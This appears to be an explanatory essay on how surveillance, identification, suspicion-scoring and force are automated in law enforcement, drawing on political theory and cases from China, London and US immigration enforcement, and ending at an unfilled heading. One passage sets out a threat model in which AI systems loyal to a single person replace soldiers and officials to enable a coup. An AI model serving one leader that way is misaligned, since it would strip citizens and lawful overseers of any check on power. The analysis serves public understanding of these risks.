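# The order in which surveillance, legal decisions and physical force are being automated

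## The steps of enforcement and the people they have needed

Automated law enforcement is the use of machines and software for work that police officers, clerks, judges and bailiffs used to do. It includes old devices such as the speed camera and newer ones such as face recognition, programs that calculate debts, and robots that patrol streets. China has the largest system. *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State* (Weber, 2025) puts the number of surveillance cameras there at 700 million, one for every two citizens. Democracies buy similar equipment. *The Authoritarian Risks of AI Surveillance* (Tokson, 2025) reports that police use face recognition in New York, Los Angeles and Chicago, and in hundreds of state and local agencies across the United States.

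Automating enforcement is a subject for political theory as much as for policing, because rules have always needed people to enforce them, and people can refuse. A president who orders soldiers to clear a parliament building depends on their obedience, and he would depend on it less if machines could do the job. One line of argument holds that machines took over watching first, are now taking over decisions and penalties, and will take over physical force last. Whether that order is right depends on what counts as a step, so the steps need to be defined before the argument can be judged.

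### From the camera to the bailiff

The enforcement chain is the series of steps from noticing that someone has broken a rule to imposing the consequence. An unpaid speeding fine goes through all of them, though the details differ between countries.

A car passes a roadside camera at 68 kilometres an hour where the limit is 50. A sensor measures the speed and the camera takes a picture. This is detection, which records an event but not who was responsible for it. Software then reads the number plate and looks it up in the vehicle register, which gives a name and an address. This is identification, and it is already imperfect, because the register lists the car's keeper, who may not have been driving.

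Adjudication, the decision on whether a person is liable and what follows, comes next. In a routine case, a clerk looks at the photograph and confirms a notice that a computer has filled in. If the keeper objects, a court may hear the case. The fine is the sanction. If the keeper ignores it, the authority adds a surcharge and may then take the money from wages or refuse to renew the driving licence. Refusing renewal is an access restriction, a penalty that withdraws a permission or service without anyone having to go anywhere. If that fails, a bailiff comes to the house to take the car. Physical force, meaning coercion of the body, begins only if the keeper stands in the way and police officers take hold of him.

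Each step can involve people to a different degree, and four levels describe most arrangements. At the manual level, a person does the work, like a constable with a stopwatch. At the assisted level, a program advises, as when a radar gun displays a speed and the officer decides what to do. At the approved level, a program proposes an action and a person must confirm it. At the automatic level, no person acts on the individual case.

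| Step | In the speeding case | Common level |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Sensor and camera record the car | Automatic |
| Identification | Software matches the plate to the register | Automatic, unless the keeper names another driver |
| Adjudication | A clerk confirms the notice; a court hears objections | Approved; manual or assisted in court |
| Sanction | Surcharge, deduction from wages, blocked licence | Approved or automatic |
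| Sanction, if the keeper still does not pay | A bailiff takes the car | Manual |
| Physical force | Police hold a keeper who resists | Manual |

The levels apply to steps, not whole systems, so saying that a country has "automated" its speeding fines means little. In practice, an approved step can also differ little from an automatic one. A clerk who confirms several hundred notices in a shift, spending a few seconds on each, meets the definition of approval but may not check anything. An automatic step still needs people. Technicians calibrate the camera, someone sets the speed at which it triggers, and an electricity company's workers keep it powered, although none of them ever see the driver's name.

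### Two kinds of cooperation

Most drivers pay when the fine arrives by post. Suppose cameras in a region catch 100,000 drivers a year and 98% pay, leaving bailiffs to visit the other 2,000. If 40% refuse instead, the cameras work just as well, but the bailiffs have 40,000 drivers to visit, and an office staffed for 2,000 cannot handle that many.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how people could lose influence over their societies as AI takes on more work, argues that democratic states depend on public compliance, the willingness to obey rules without being forced. Even keeping order and collecting taxes work in a democracy because most citizens comply without constant coercion, according to the paper. It makes a weaker claim about autocracies, that even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security apparatus and is somewhat restrained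 by the threat of an uprising or a coup.

The other kind is enforcer cooperation, the willingness of police, officials, guards and soldiers to carry out orders. A government can keep one kind and lose the other. In November 2022, thousands of people in China protested against covid lockdowns. Weber describes a failure of public compliance and does not suggest that the police wavered. In Seoul in 2024, as Tokson recounts, soldiers sent to take over the National Assembly held back and did not fire on the unarmed people pushing against them.

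A government needs more from its enforcers when the public stops complying. Replacing a bailiff with a machine removes a person who might have refused to go, but it doesn't make the driver any more willing to pay.

### Rulers and those who obey them

The idea that rulers depend on the obedience of others is much older than these machines. Étienne de La Boétie, later a judge in Bordeaux, wrote the classic statement of it around 1550, while still a student. In *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude* (English translation 1942), he asks how whole nations can suffer under one tyrant "who has no other power than the power they give him". He argues that the tyrant has only two eyes, two hands and one body, so his subjects must supply the eyes that spy on them, the arms that beat them and the feet that trample their cities. They therefore don't need to attack him, and would be free "at once" if they resolved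 "to serve no more".

This is weak practical advice, because one person who resolves to serve no more goes to prison. The argument works only if a great many people resolve it together. Later in the discourse, La Boétie describes the subjects more realistically, as a chain of supporters. Five or six men have the tyrant's ear, six hundred profit under them, and the six hundred maintain six thousand, whom they put in charge of provinces and finances. Hundreds of thousands or even millions are tied to the tyrant through this chain. So the people whose help he needs also have something to lose by withdrawing it. La Boétie doubted that palace guards offered much protection, claiming that more Roman emperors were killed by their own archers than were saved by them.

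The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that even a despot depends on the opinion of his soldiers. In *Of the First Principles of Government*, he reasons that force is always on the side of the governed, because they are many and their governors few. Rulers therefore depend on opinion alone, by which he chiefly means the belief that the government is useful and the belief that it has a right to power and protects a right to property. He then considers military despotism, the hardest case for his thesis. He grants that an Egyptian sultan or a Roman emperor could drive ordinary people "like brute beasts", against their wishes. But the ruler had to lead the soldiers who kept him in power, his mamluks or praetorian guard, "like men, by their opinion".

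In the terms used above, Hume concedes that a ruler can do without the public's willing compliance but denies that he can do without his enforcers' cooperation. He argues that fear cannot be the foundation of a tyrant's power because a single man's "bodily force can reach but a small way". Any power beyond that reach depends on what other people believe, or on what each of them supposes the others believe. Hume had no reason to doubt that premise, but a machine able to use force on command would put it in question.

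Gene Sharp, the American theorist of nonviolent struggle, turned the old argument into a strategy. Sharp (1990), in *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle*, lists six sources of a ruler's power: authority, human resources, skills and knowledge, habits and attitudes of obedience, material resources, and sanctions. He argues that all six depend on cooperation that people can withhold. *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power*, an essay on his work, treats this as a theory of consent. Sharp also addresses a difficulty that La Boétie left open, which is that subjects without independent organisations are easy to defeat "one by one". He concludes that refusal has to be collective and continue while the government punishes it.

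Sharp recognizes that a ruler who loses the obedience of one part of the population can send loyal police and soldiers against it. He replies that the police and soldiers are also the ruler's helpers, that something other than punishment holds them together, and that they may become lax or mutiny. He adds that the more extensive and detailed a ruler's control is, the more assistance it requires. For most of history, that assistance grew roughly in proportion to the work, so reading a million letters took a thousand times as many readers as reading a thousand. Software can read more letters without a proportional increase in readers, so Sharp's rule now has to be checked for each step of enforcement.

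### The argument with machines in it

Feldstein (2019), in *How Artificial Intelligence Is Reshaping Repression*, explains why an autocrat would want to rely less on security forces. Repression by these forces takes a great deal of labour, and the amount grows over time. It also creates what economists call a principal-agent problem, in which the person who gives the orders and the person who carries them out have different interests. Police and soldiers could use the same weapons and organisation that let them crush an opposition equally well against the ruler. Feldstein argues that digital surveillance eases both problems because it needs fewer people and frightens citizens into conformity with less physical violence.

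Feldstein's own main example is more mixed. In Xinjiang, where China has detained a million or more people, mostly Uyghurs, the state combined data analysis with camps and with police stations every few hundred feet, staffed by tens of thousands of agents. Reported budgets for security projects there rose from $27 million in 2015 to more than $1 billion in the first quarter of 2017. Feldstein says a comparable system without AI would have cost far more, which is plausible, but he doesn't estimate how much.

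Feldstein also reports that coups accounted for 48.6 per cent of autocrats' exits from power between 1946 and 1988, but only 13 per cent between 1989 and 2017, when popular revolt and electoral defeat became the most common causes. He concludes that the public now threatens such rulers more than insiders do. But the figures do not cleanly separate the two kinds of cooperation, because a revolt may succeed only once soldiers have decided not to stop it, and it would still be counted as a revolt.

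Kulveit and colleagues argue that automation would weaken two restraints that a security apparatus places on the government it serves. First, if the government antagonises the apparatus too much, or does too much harm to the part of the population its members come from, they can overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Second, the members can use their discretion to refuse particular orders, either as an organisation or individually. The first restraint limits what a government dares to order and may leave no visible trace, while a refusal is visible when the order is given.

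Tokson applies the argument to policing and treats it as a matter of degree. A largely automated police force needs fewer officers, so a commander who wants a monopoly of force in a city or county has fewer people to win over. Each officer removed is one fewer person who might hesitate or talk to a journalist. In the extreme case, Tokson imagines one person controlling an area through an automated system, with no human allies.

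*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, considers what could happen if AI replaced the people rulers depend on. Even dictators need military personnel, civil servants and workers today, they write, and this spreads power through a society. AI systems that could do all this work might be loyal to a single person. Strikes would then lose their effect, and the new ruler could replace even the supporters who had helped him to power. They write that this would require AI far more capable than any that existed at the time, including robots able to replace soldiers fully. They also expect pressure to make such systems follow the law, so they do not think the systems would obey one leader by default. But AI might not have to replace everyone. They note that coups have succeeded with a few battalions where the plotters could keep the rest of the army from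 intervening.

### The ordering claim

None of these arguments addresses the order in which the steps will be automated. The ordering claim is that machines already do most of the detection and identification, that adjudication and sanctions are following, and that physical force will come last. If force is the last step to need people, Hume's point about the guards implies that a ruler who has automated everything else still has to lead some people "like men".

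Weber comes closest to making the claim, using La Boétie's imagery but with the organs now belonging to the state itself. Over the past decade, he writes, the Chinese Communist Party has had "eyes and ears, and even a brain", in the form of cameras and phones that collect data and computing centres that make sense of it. The system has lacked limbs. It can make a train ticket fail or stop a connected car from starting, but it has needed human enforcers to fetch someone. As of October 2025, police robots in China could identify suspicious behaviour but were not allowed to arrest anyone, a limit the police summed up as "digital assistants, not digital deciders".

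Weber's "brain" covers both identification and adjudication, which are separate steps in the enforcement chain. Working out from camera data who attended a protest is identification, and deciding that those people may not use public transport for two days is adjudication. Weber describes his example of software making that decision as hypothetical. The nearest real system he reports is one that Lenovo introduced in March 2025, with the cities of Wuyishan and Yichang as its first sites. It can suggest and execute decisions, but people set its goals and approve crucial decisions.

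Weber thinks robots in China will move from supporting police officers to arresting dissidents. Drones already follow protesters there, and the police in one district of Hangzhou presented a humanoid robot in March 2025. His prediction is a forecast about one country, and he does not conclude that such robots would make the party safe. The party could manage with fewer police officers, but it would still have to govern 1.4 billion people, and he argues that no number of cameras and robots will make their behaviour predictable.

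## Automatic detection and identification of people

A street camera records events, but a person watching the screen or a program analysing the footage has to detect them. Face recognition is the best-documented attempt to automate both detection and identification. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests the software continuously, and British police publish figures on how they use it.

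### From a face to an alert

London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) use live face recognition, which compares passers-by with a watchlist while they are still in the street. Police staff first choose whom to put on the watchlist and load a photograph of each person. A neural network then converts each photograph into a list of numbers called a template. Its developers trained it to produce similar templates for pictures of the same person and dissimilar templates for pictures of different people.

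Software locates each face in the street video, straightens it and makes a template in the same way. It compares this template with each one on the watchlist and gives each pair a similarity score. The score is often the cosine of the angle between the two templates, which are lists of numbers treated as vectors.

The score then has to pass a threshold. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a presentation by a NIST scientist, gives a toy example in which the three best candidates score 3.142, 2.998 and 1.626. With the threshold at 3.0, the system returns only the first. The score is not a probability, and each developer uses its own scale. Whoever sets the threshold is choosing which error to accept, because raising it reduces false alerts but makes the system miss more people who are on the list.

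If a score passes the threshold, nearby officers receive an alert with the two pictures. One officer compares the pictures, looks at the person and decides whether to walk over. Live face recognition used this way is at the approved level of automation. The same software can run at the automatic level, which engineers call "lights out". For example, an airline gate can open when a passenger's face matches.

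### Why longer lists produce more false matches

Unlocking a phone requires a one-to-one comparison, in which the software only decides whether the face belongs to the owner. It scores how similar the two faces are and reports a match if the score reaches a set threshold. The false match rate is the proportion of comparisons between two different people that score at or above that threshold. Checking a face against a watchlist requires a one-to-many search, in which a stranger avoids a false match only if their face scores below the threshold against everyone on the list.

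Suppose the false match rate is m, the list has N people and the comparisons are independent. The chance that someone who is not on the list will match at least one person who is on it is 1 − (1 − m)^N. While the result is small, this is close to N × m. With a false match rate of one in a million, the chance grows as follows:

| People on the list | Chance that a stranger matches someone |
|---|---|
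| 1 | 0.0001% |
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 12 million | more than 99.99% |

To keep the chance at 0.3% with 12 million people on the list, the threshold would have to be strict enough for a false match rate of about one in four billion.

NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) warns that this formula does not fit every product. Some algorithms index the templates and never compare a face with all of them, and others adjust the scores to the list. For some of these, the false alarm rate stays roughly flat as the list grows.

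False match rates also differ between groups. NIST gives a hypothetical example of a list with 20,000 women and 80,000 men, where the false match rate is one in 100,000 between women and one in ten million between men. About 20% of women who are not on the list would match someone on it, compared with 0.8% of men. In NIST's real tests, one algorithm produced false matches for East Asian women about 200 times as often as for East European women. The test list held more than three times as many East Asian women as East European women, but that explains only a small part of the gap. For another algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times that of East European women, so buyers can avoid much of the problem by choosing an algorithm carefully.

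### How accurate the software is

In NIST's largest test, algorithms search 12 million police mugshots. Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification*, a vendor's page on the results, gives the best miss rate as 0.12%, with the threshold set so that 0.3% of searches for people not on the list return a false match. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* reported the equivalent success rate, 99.88%, for the French company Idemia in 2023, and the leaders have probably improved since. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that it ranked first in this test and had cut its errors on visa and border photographs by more than 40% in a year, but it gave no error rates.

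Even middling products do well in one-to-one tests. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that one product ranked 112th among more than 350 in its best category. The product failed to match two pictures of the same person 1.08% of the time, at a false match rate of one in a million.

These rates depend on usable photographs. Grother says that a leading algorithm will find a person every time if the database contains a fairly recent picture, nobody has manipulated the image and its quality is good enough. He tested this on himself by placing a 2004 portrait among pictures of 12 million other people. Ten algorithms found it from other pictures of him, including one taken in shadow and one in full profile, but with some photographs nearly all of them failed. Sunglasses did not prevent a match in an earlier version of the test.

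Aging is a bigger problem. Clearview AI, an American company, submitted an algorithm in 2024 that missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men when the stored picture was ten years old and showed them as young teenagers. Masks and other coverings hide part of what the software measures. Very small images can cause false matches as well as missed ones, because a face only 32 pixels wide can get a high similarity score when compared with a stranger's. A distant security camera may therefore miss the right person and match the wrong one.

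### Wrongful arrests and the person who checks

Two of the best-known wrongful arrests happened after software linked a picture of the real suspect to an innocent man. In both cases, police ran the search after the crime rather than responding to a live alert. Police in New Jersey arrested Nijeer Parks in 2019, and he spent ten days in jail although he had been about 30 miles away during the crime. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of stealing watches and held him for about 30 hours.

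The way these searches work makes such mistakes likely. In what NIST calls investigation mode, the system returns a fixed number of candidates, perhaps eight, ranked by score, even if their scores fall below the threshold. If the culprit's photograph is not in the database, all eight are innocent, and it is up to the investigator to reject them all. Applying a threshold helps only if the investigator keeps to it. Grother outlines a search procedure for Clearview in which a first search returns nobody, and the investigator may then lower the threshold and receive two leads.

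Having a person confirm the match is a weaker safeguard than it appears. Grother concludes that software is now far better than people at comparing unfamiliar faces, especially if the people are tired, hurried or untrained. Accuracy varies widely even among forensic examiners. People can still do better at ruling someone out, for example by spotting a small mark that appears in only one picture. They can also use information that is not in the picture, and an investigator adds more by asking where the suspect was that day than by looking at the two photographs again.

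In February 2024, a live facial recognition system in London misidentified Shaun Thompson, a community worker. Officers stopped him and continued questioning him after he showed them identity documents. He later joined a court challenge to the Metropolitan Police's use of the technology, but the court ruled for the police.

Shops have made similar errors. The US Federal Trade Commission found that a system at the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had produced thousands of false matches, and in 2023 it barred the company for five years from using face recognition for surveillance. NIST notes that almost everyone who walks past a watchlist camera is not on the list, so bystanders suffer the consequences of its false matches.

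### Number plates and phones

Identifying a vehicle by its number plate is easier than identifying a person by their face. Software reads the plate and searches for the same characters in a list of stolen or wanted vehicles. Because the comparison is exact, a longer list does not produce more and more near matches, as it does with faces. Errors come from misread characters, copied plates and bad records.

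License plate readers can lead to wrongful stops when officers do not check the car against the alert. In August 2020, police in Aurora, Colorado, ordered Brittney Gilliam and the children with her out of their car at gunpoint. A license plate reader had matched her plate to a stolen vehicle, but that vehicle was a motorcycle from Montana with the same plate number. Even a correct match identifies only the person the vehicle is registered to, who may not be driving it.

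Phones can be located without cameras. A phone regularly contacts nearby masts, so the operator's records show roughly where it has been, and apps that use satellite positioning can be much more precise. The account or SIM card registration links the phone to a name. These methods locate a device more reliably than they identify its user, because people lend phones and leave them at home. In 2018, police in Arizona arrested Jorge Molina for murder, partly because Google's location data placed a device signed in to his account near the shooting, and released him after almost a week. Weber reports that Chinese police use phone tracking to keep dissidents away from government offices, which works only while the dissidents carry their phones.

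### Coverage in four places

No official count of China's cameras exists. Weber gives no source for his figure of 700 million. Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) cite an estimate of 600 million in *The party's AI*, a report from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI). That would mean one camera for every 2.3 people instead of one for every two. This difference matters less than how many cameras the police can search and how many feed face recognition, which neither figure measures.

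Weber reports that Chinese cities and provinces bought their camera systems from different companies, and that police software often does not work with other services in the same city. Two regional projects, one around Beijing and one around Shanghai, now combine data on areas with about 283 million people, a fifth of China's population. Surveillance in the countryside is growing, partly through drones, but data from Tibet still reaches Beijing through layers of officials. Ryan and colleagues find that most commercial language models handle Uyghur and Tibetan too poorly to monitor what people say in them, and that the state is paying for models that can.

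British coverage is much thinner but better documented. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 arrests from live face recognition between September 2024 and September 2025. The cameras scanned more than three million faces in that time, and the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* gives the force's false alert rate as 0.0003%, or about ten people. The force's later statement, *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, reports more than 2,100 arrests to date and 12 false alerts in the previous year.

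The Met has also tried replacing its camera vans with fixed cameras on lampposts in Croydon, south London. UKPOL's *Met Police Says Facial Recognition Pilot Helped Arrest Wanted Offenders* reports 173 arrests there between October 2025 and March 2026, one for every 35 minutes of operation. The cameras scanned 470,000 faces and produced one false alert, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*.

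A low false alert rate does not make a deployment useful. According to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), the British Transport Police scanned more than 330,000 faces at London railway stations and received a single alert, which was wrong. That is a false alert rate of 0.0003%, the same as the Met's. By contrast, Sussex Police told reporters that they had scanned 180,000 faces and that all 61 alerts were correct, according to Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*. None of these figures includes wanted people who walked past without triggering an alert, because the police cannot count them.

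Eight of the Met's ten false alerts involved black people. The force called the sample very small and the imbalance not statistically significant, but its significance depends on what share of the people scanned were black. If half were, chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten about 5% of the time. If a third were, the figure would be about 0.3%. NIST has also found that false matches are generally more common for African faces, which is another reason not to dismiss the imbalance.

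In the United States, companies have built wide coverage by linking cameras that were bought locally. Flock Safety, the best-known supplier of number-plate readers, lets a police department search readings from other departments that have agreed to share them, including those in other states. In 2025, journalists found that local officers had used this network to run searches for immigration authorities. A town that buys cameras to find stolen cars may therefore also help track people for other purposes, such as immigration enforcement.

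In 2025, immigration agents also began using Mobile Fortify, a phone app that photographs a person's face and searches government databases for a match. An agent still chooses whom to photograph and makes any arrest. But Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, said immigration officials had described a match as a "definitive" determination of a person's status that an agent could trust over a birth certificate. If agents follow that rule, the app's result determines the identification, even though an agent is present.

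Moscow has more than 200,000 cameras, many of them in the metro, and has used them against political protest. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed activist. Police found pictures of him on the messaging service Telegram, worked out who he was and stopped him in a metro station a week later. A court fined him for failing to give notice of his demonstration. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that police had used face recognition, which the Russian government had not denied, and ruled that they had violated his rights to privacy and free expression. Police had detected the offence by monitoring the internet, not through the cameras, and face recognition then helped them to identify and find him.

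### How far the two steps are automated

The table shows where people still act in five common uses.

| Use | Who chooses the target | Who confirms the match | Who goes to the scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live face recognition in London | Police staff compile a watchlist | An officer in the street | Officers |
| Face search after a crime | An investigator submits a picture | An investigator | Officers |
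| Number-plate reader, wanted car | Police staff maintain a list | An officer, if he looks | Officers |
| Speed camera | Nobody; it records every speeding car | A clerk, or nobody | Nobody, unless the fine goes unpaid |
| Face-operated boarding gate | The airline supplies a passenger list | Nobody | Nobody |

Detection is already largely automated where someone can define the target in advance, such as a speed, a plate, a listed face or a forbidden phrase. Ryan and colleagues report that Chinese censorship software flags and deletes banned posts within seconds, although more than 100 job advertisements show that companies still hire reviewers for political judgement. Detection of most ordinary crime is not largely automated. Police usually learn of a burglary or a fraud from the victim, and a camera outside the house may only help them afterwards.

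Newer software lets police search for more kinds of targets. According to Weber, Chinese police can now search hundreds of thousands of cameras for a person in a green hoodie or a car that has moved in an unusual way. Yet officials can watch an event for weeks and still misjudge it. In 2024, students in Henan province began cycling 65 kilometres to the city of Kaifeng at night. The authorities monitored these rides with cameras and drones from early on, but were still shocked when tens of thousands of students joined in.

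In identification, the claim holds for the search but only partly for the decision to accept a match. No police force could compare three million faces with a watchlist by hand. Software attaches a name without human help when the record is exact, as with a number plate, or when a mistake does little harm, as at a boarding gate. Before an arrest, a person normally confirms the match, but the arrests of Williams and Parks show that this check can be cursory. A match yields a name only if someone has already stored the face with one. That is far more likely in a country with a national register of identity photographs than on a London street where cameras compare faces with a short list.

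## Software that turns surveillance data into suspicion

A face match at a railway station shows police where a man was at nine o'clock, but not whether he matters to them. He may be commuting or on his way to a protest. To find out, someone has to compare the sighting with whatever else the state knows about him. This work falls between identification and adjudication in the enforcement chain, and it used to take many people. Weber recounts in *Data-Centric Authoritarianism* that in communist East Germany, devices might record a conversation, but officers still had to go through the tape and interpret it.

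Software now does much of this sorting. It joins records about the same person, maps that person's contacts, reads messages and ranks people for attention.

### Joining records and mapping contacts

Two databases are easy to join if they share an identifier. Suppose the camera system stores an identity card number with each face, the railway stores one with each ticket, and the phone company stores one with each SIM card. A program that looks up the same number in all three can show a person's face, journey and phone together. Without a shared number, it has to compare names, birth dates and addresses, and it will sometimes merge two people's records or split one person's records in two. Weber (2025) reports in *Why DeepSeek Is So Dangerous* that Chinese authorities linked data from cameras and other devices to identity cards and phone serial numbers.

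Joined records also show who knows whom. A program can treat each person as a point and each call or shared address as a link, then list everyone within one or two links of a known activist. If everyone has 100 contacts and none overlap, the list grows to 10,000 people at two links and a million at three. Analysts therefore give more weight to frequent contacts, or to people connected to several suspects, although a dentist who treats several suspects would also rank highly.

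Ranking combines such signals into a score, much as the programs that advise courts and patrols do with other data. Police can act on everyone who scores above a threshold, or work down the list from the top until they run out of time.

Chinese platforms that combine data from across a city are known as "city brains". Ryan and colleagues describe one in Shanghai's Pudong district, launched in 2018, which tracks 150 "vital signs" ranging from emergency calls to waste disposal violations. In 2021, Western media reported that it was connected to at least 290,000 cameras. In 2023, one town in the district sought software to spot illegally parked vehicles and raise an alarm when a crowd gathered. A police newspaper reported in 2020 that a similar system in Hangzhou had recognised a fugitive in the street and that officers had arrested him within 17 minutes.

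Ryan and colleagues warn that the officials who adopt these systems and the companies that sell them both have a motive to exaggerate what the systems can do. They did not examine the claims in detail, and they accept that some of the claimed capabilities may be marketing or propaganda. The Pudong town's purchasing document, which promised software that would "intelligently enforce the law" against street vendors and people drying bicycles on the street, shows what officials wanted to buy. The Hangzhou arrest is somewhat better evidence because it is an actual event, but the account comes from a police newspaper, which has little reason to count the fugitives the system missed.

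Divided ownership also makes the data harder to combine. Minxin Pei, a political scientist at Claremont McKenna College, compared China's two best-known camera programmes in an interview with Kuo (2024), in *The Sentinel State*. The police run Skynet, which covers cities, and only they have access to it. Local Communist Party committees are responsible for Sharp Eyes, which also covers much of the countryside. Local governments, businesses and housing estates paid for many of its parts. Police can use Sharp Eyes too, but Pei thinks it may be less advanced and less secure than Skynet.

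### What language models have added

Older monitoring software mostly looked for words on a list or sorted material into fixed categories. Large language models, programs trained on vast amounts of text, can also summarise a message, translate it or extract an address from a badly formatted document. Police and immigration agencies have adopted them for all these tasks since 2023.

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) provides some of the clearest documentation of such software in its published inventory of AI systems. The 2025 entry *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing* covers tips that the public sends to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). A language model adds a short summary to each tip, which an analyst sees before the details. The system helps staff find urgent cases sooner and, according to Tech Policy Press, can also translate tips. Summarising a false or malicious tip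 doesn't make it true, but may make it look more orderly.

ICE also uses ELITE, a tool made by the data company Palantir. 404 Media's *ELITE* reports that the tool fills a map with possible deportation targets, opens a dossier on each person and gives a "confidence score" for the person's current address. ICE uses the map to find places where many people it might detain could be living. According to DHS's *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, the tool uses a language model to extract addresses from criminal records and warrants that officers would otherwise have to read themselves.

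DHS first presumed that this use was "high-impact", then decided that it was not. The label applies when an AI system's output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) reports that DHS gave the label to 35 other law-enforcement uses in 2025. The decision may make sense for address extraction alone, but it is harder to defend if officers use the resulting map to choose which streets to raid.

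ELITE also uses addresses that people gave for other reasons. It draws on data from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, according to Fortune (2026). Court filings show that Medicaid officials improperly shared data on millions of people with immigration officials in January 2026, and that ICE passed it to Palantir. Palantir told NPR that the dataset had since been purged (*ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir*).

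In 2025, many local police forces in China announced that they had added models from the Chinese company DeepSeek to their systems. Ryan and colleagues cite police in Weiyuan, a county in Gansu province, who say their version analyses suspects' movements and the features of vehicles. The researchers judge that city brains are still at an early stage in using such models, and that the main benefit is probably in handling large amounts of data. Police outside China can also search video by description. Weber reports that Lenovo runs a system in Barcelona that lets police and city staff search and summarise large amounts of footage.

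The potential effect of language models is clearer for minority languages. A state that wants to monitor writing in Tibetan needs people who can read it, and companies have little commercial reason to build good models for six million people. In 2023, China's education ministry set up a laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing to develop models for Mongolian, Tibetan, Uyghur and Korean. The laboratory wants to build a platform that follows online discussion in these languages, analyses its mood and issues early warnings. Ryan and colleagues document the aim and the funding, but they do not show that the platform works. In 2025, Chinese companies were still advertising for human reviewers who could read Tibetan and Uyghur.

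### Ten threats among a million people

This software can sort people faster than officers could, but the police still have to decide how suspicious someone must look before they act. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma. They argue that a ruler can't avoid both wrongly flagging people and missing opponents, and that reducing one error increases the other, as with a face-recognition threshold. Wrongly flagging people wastes police time and causes resentment.

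Their example is a system that scans a million people, of whom ten are real threats, and is 99% accurate. "Accurate" has to mean two things here: the system flags 99% of the threats and clears 99% of everyone else. (Overall accuracy alone would mean little, since a program that never flagged anyone would be right about 99.999% of the population.) The calculation is then:

- Threats flagged: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9
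- Innocent people flagged: 999,990 × 0.01 = about 10,000
- Share of flags that are right: 9.9 ÷ (9.9 + 10,000) = about 0.1%, or one in a thousand

The cause is that the base rate, the share of the population that has the trait in question, is low. If 100 people in the million were threats, about one flag in a hundred would be correct.

Someone then has to check the flags. If an analyst spends half an hour on each, 10,000 flags take 5,000 hours, or a month's work for about 31 people. For China's 1.4 billion people, the same error rate gives 14 million flags, or a month's work for about 44,000 people. China could afford their wages. Ryan and colleagues found that Chinese companies commonly offer content reviewers between 3,000 and 6,000 yuan a month, and even at 6,000 yuan the total would be about $37 million. But an analyst cannot establish in half an hour at a desk whether someone is planning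 a protest. If each check took an officer two days, checking every flag would take 1.4 million of China's roughly two million uniformed police a month, and the work would start again with the next scan.

Anastasopoulos and Lian recognise that the task is easier when the state already has a suspect. Live face recognition in London produces few false alerts partly because it only looks for faces on a list. ELITE also appears to look mainly for the addresses of people ICE already considers possible targets. The calculation applies to systems that search a whole population for people nobody yet suspects.

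### Better software and tolerant governments

Anastasopoulos and Lian claim that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic. More processing power can't change the base rate, but a better model could flag a smaller share of innocent people, and that makes a large difference. The table shows the results for the same ten threats, assuming that the system still finds 99% of them.

| Share of innocent people flagged | Innocent people flagged per million | Share of flags that are right |
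|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 50% |

A second automatic check could reduce the number of innocent people flagged. Suppose another program examines only the people whom the first one flagged, is also 99% accurate and makes its mistakes independently. It would clear all but about 100 of the 10,000 innocent people and miss almost none of the threats. Language models could read all 10,000 people's messages, saving the 5,000 hours that analysts would need at half an hour per person. But the two programs' mistakes may not be independent. For example, both may flag a student who writes about a banned book for a class. If the second program cleared only half of the false flags, 5,000 innocent people would remain flagged.

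Developers would also struggle to measure how accurate such a system was. Someone can check whether a face match is right, but it is much harder to establish whether a person would have organised a protest, particularly if the police warned them first. Anastasopoulos and Lian add that people change their behaviour once they know what the system looks for, by using new slang or leaving their phones at home. Local officials also distort the data, hiding incidents when their superiors want calm and inflating threats when they want vigilance. Companies that overstate their products' reliability make the errors harder for rulers to notice. These problems are better reasons than the arithmetic to expect prediction to stay poor. They mean that some error will remain, though not necessarily enough to stop a determined government.

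Such a government may also accept a great many false positives. In Xinjiang, police used a program called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to pick out people for investigation and arrest, and the innocent people it flagged suffered for its mistakes. Ryan and colleagues report that early versions misidentified some people and wrongly classed others as high-risk, but that police had orders to follow the program without question.

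In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Minxin Pei* (2024), Pei estimates that two Chinese watch lists already hold between 7.3 and 12.7 million people together, slightly under 1% of the population. That is not far from the 14 million people whom the 99% accurate system would flag, which looked like too many to investigate properly. The state copes because most people on the lists get much less than a proper investigation. But Pei thinks the system is near its limit, and that another 1% of the population turning to protest could overwhelm it.

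Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that tolerance also has political limits. They expect governments to tighten controls until people get angry and then loosen them abruptly, a cycle they call "threshold whiplash". Their main example is the end of China's zero-covid policy, when the government eased restrictions in December 2022 after protests in many cities. The example fits the theory only loosely because, although wrongly assigned health codes had caused resentment, people were also protesting against the lockdowns themselves, which a more accurate program would not have ended.

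### Informers, police visits and cameras

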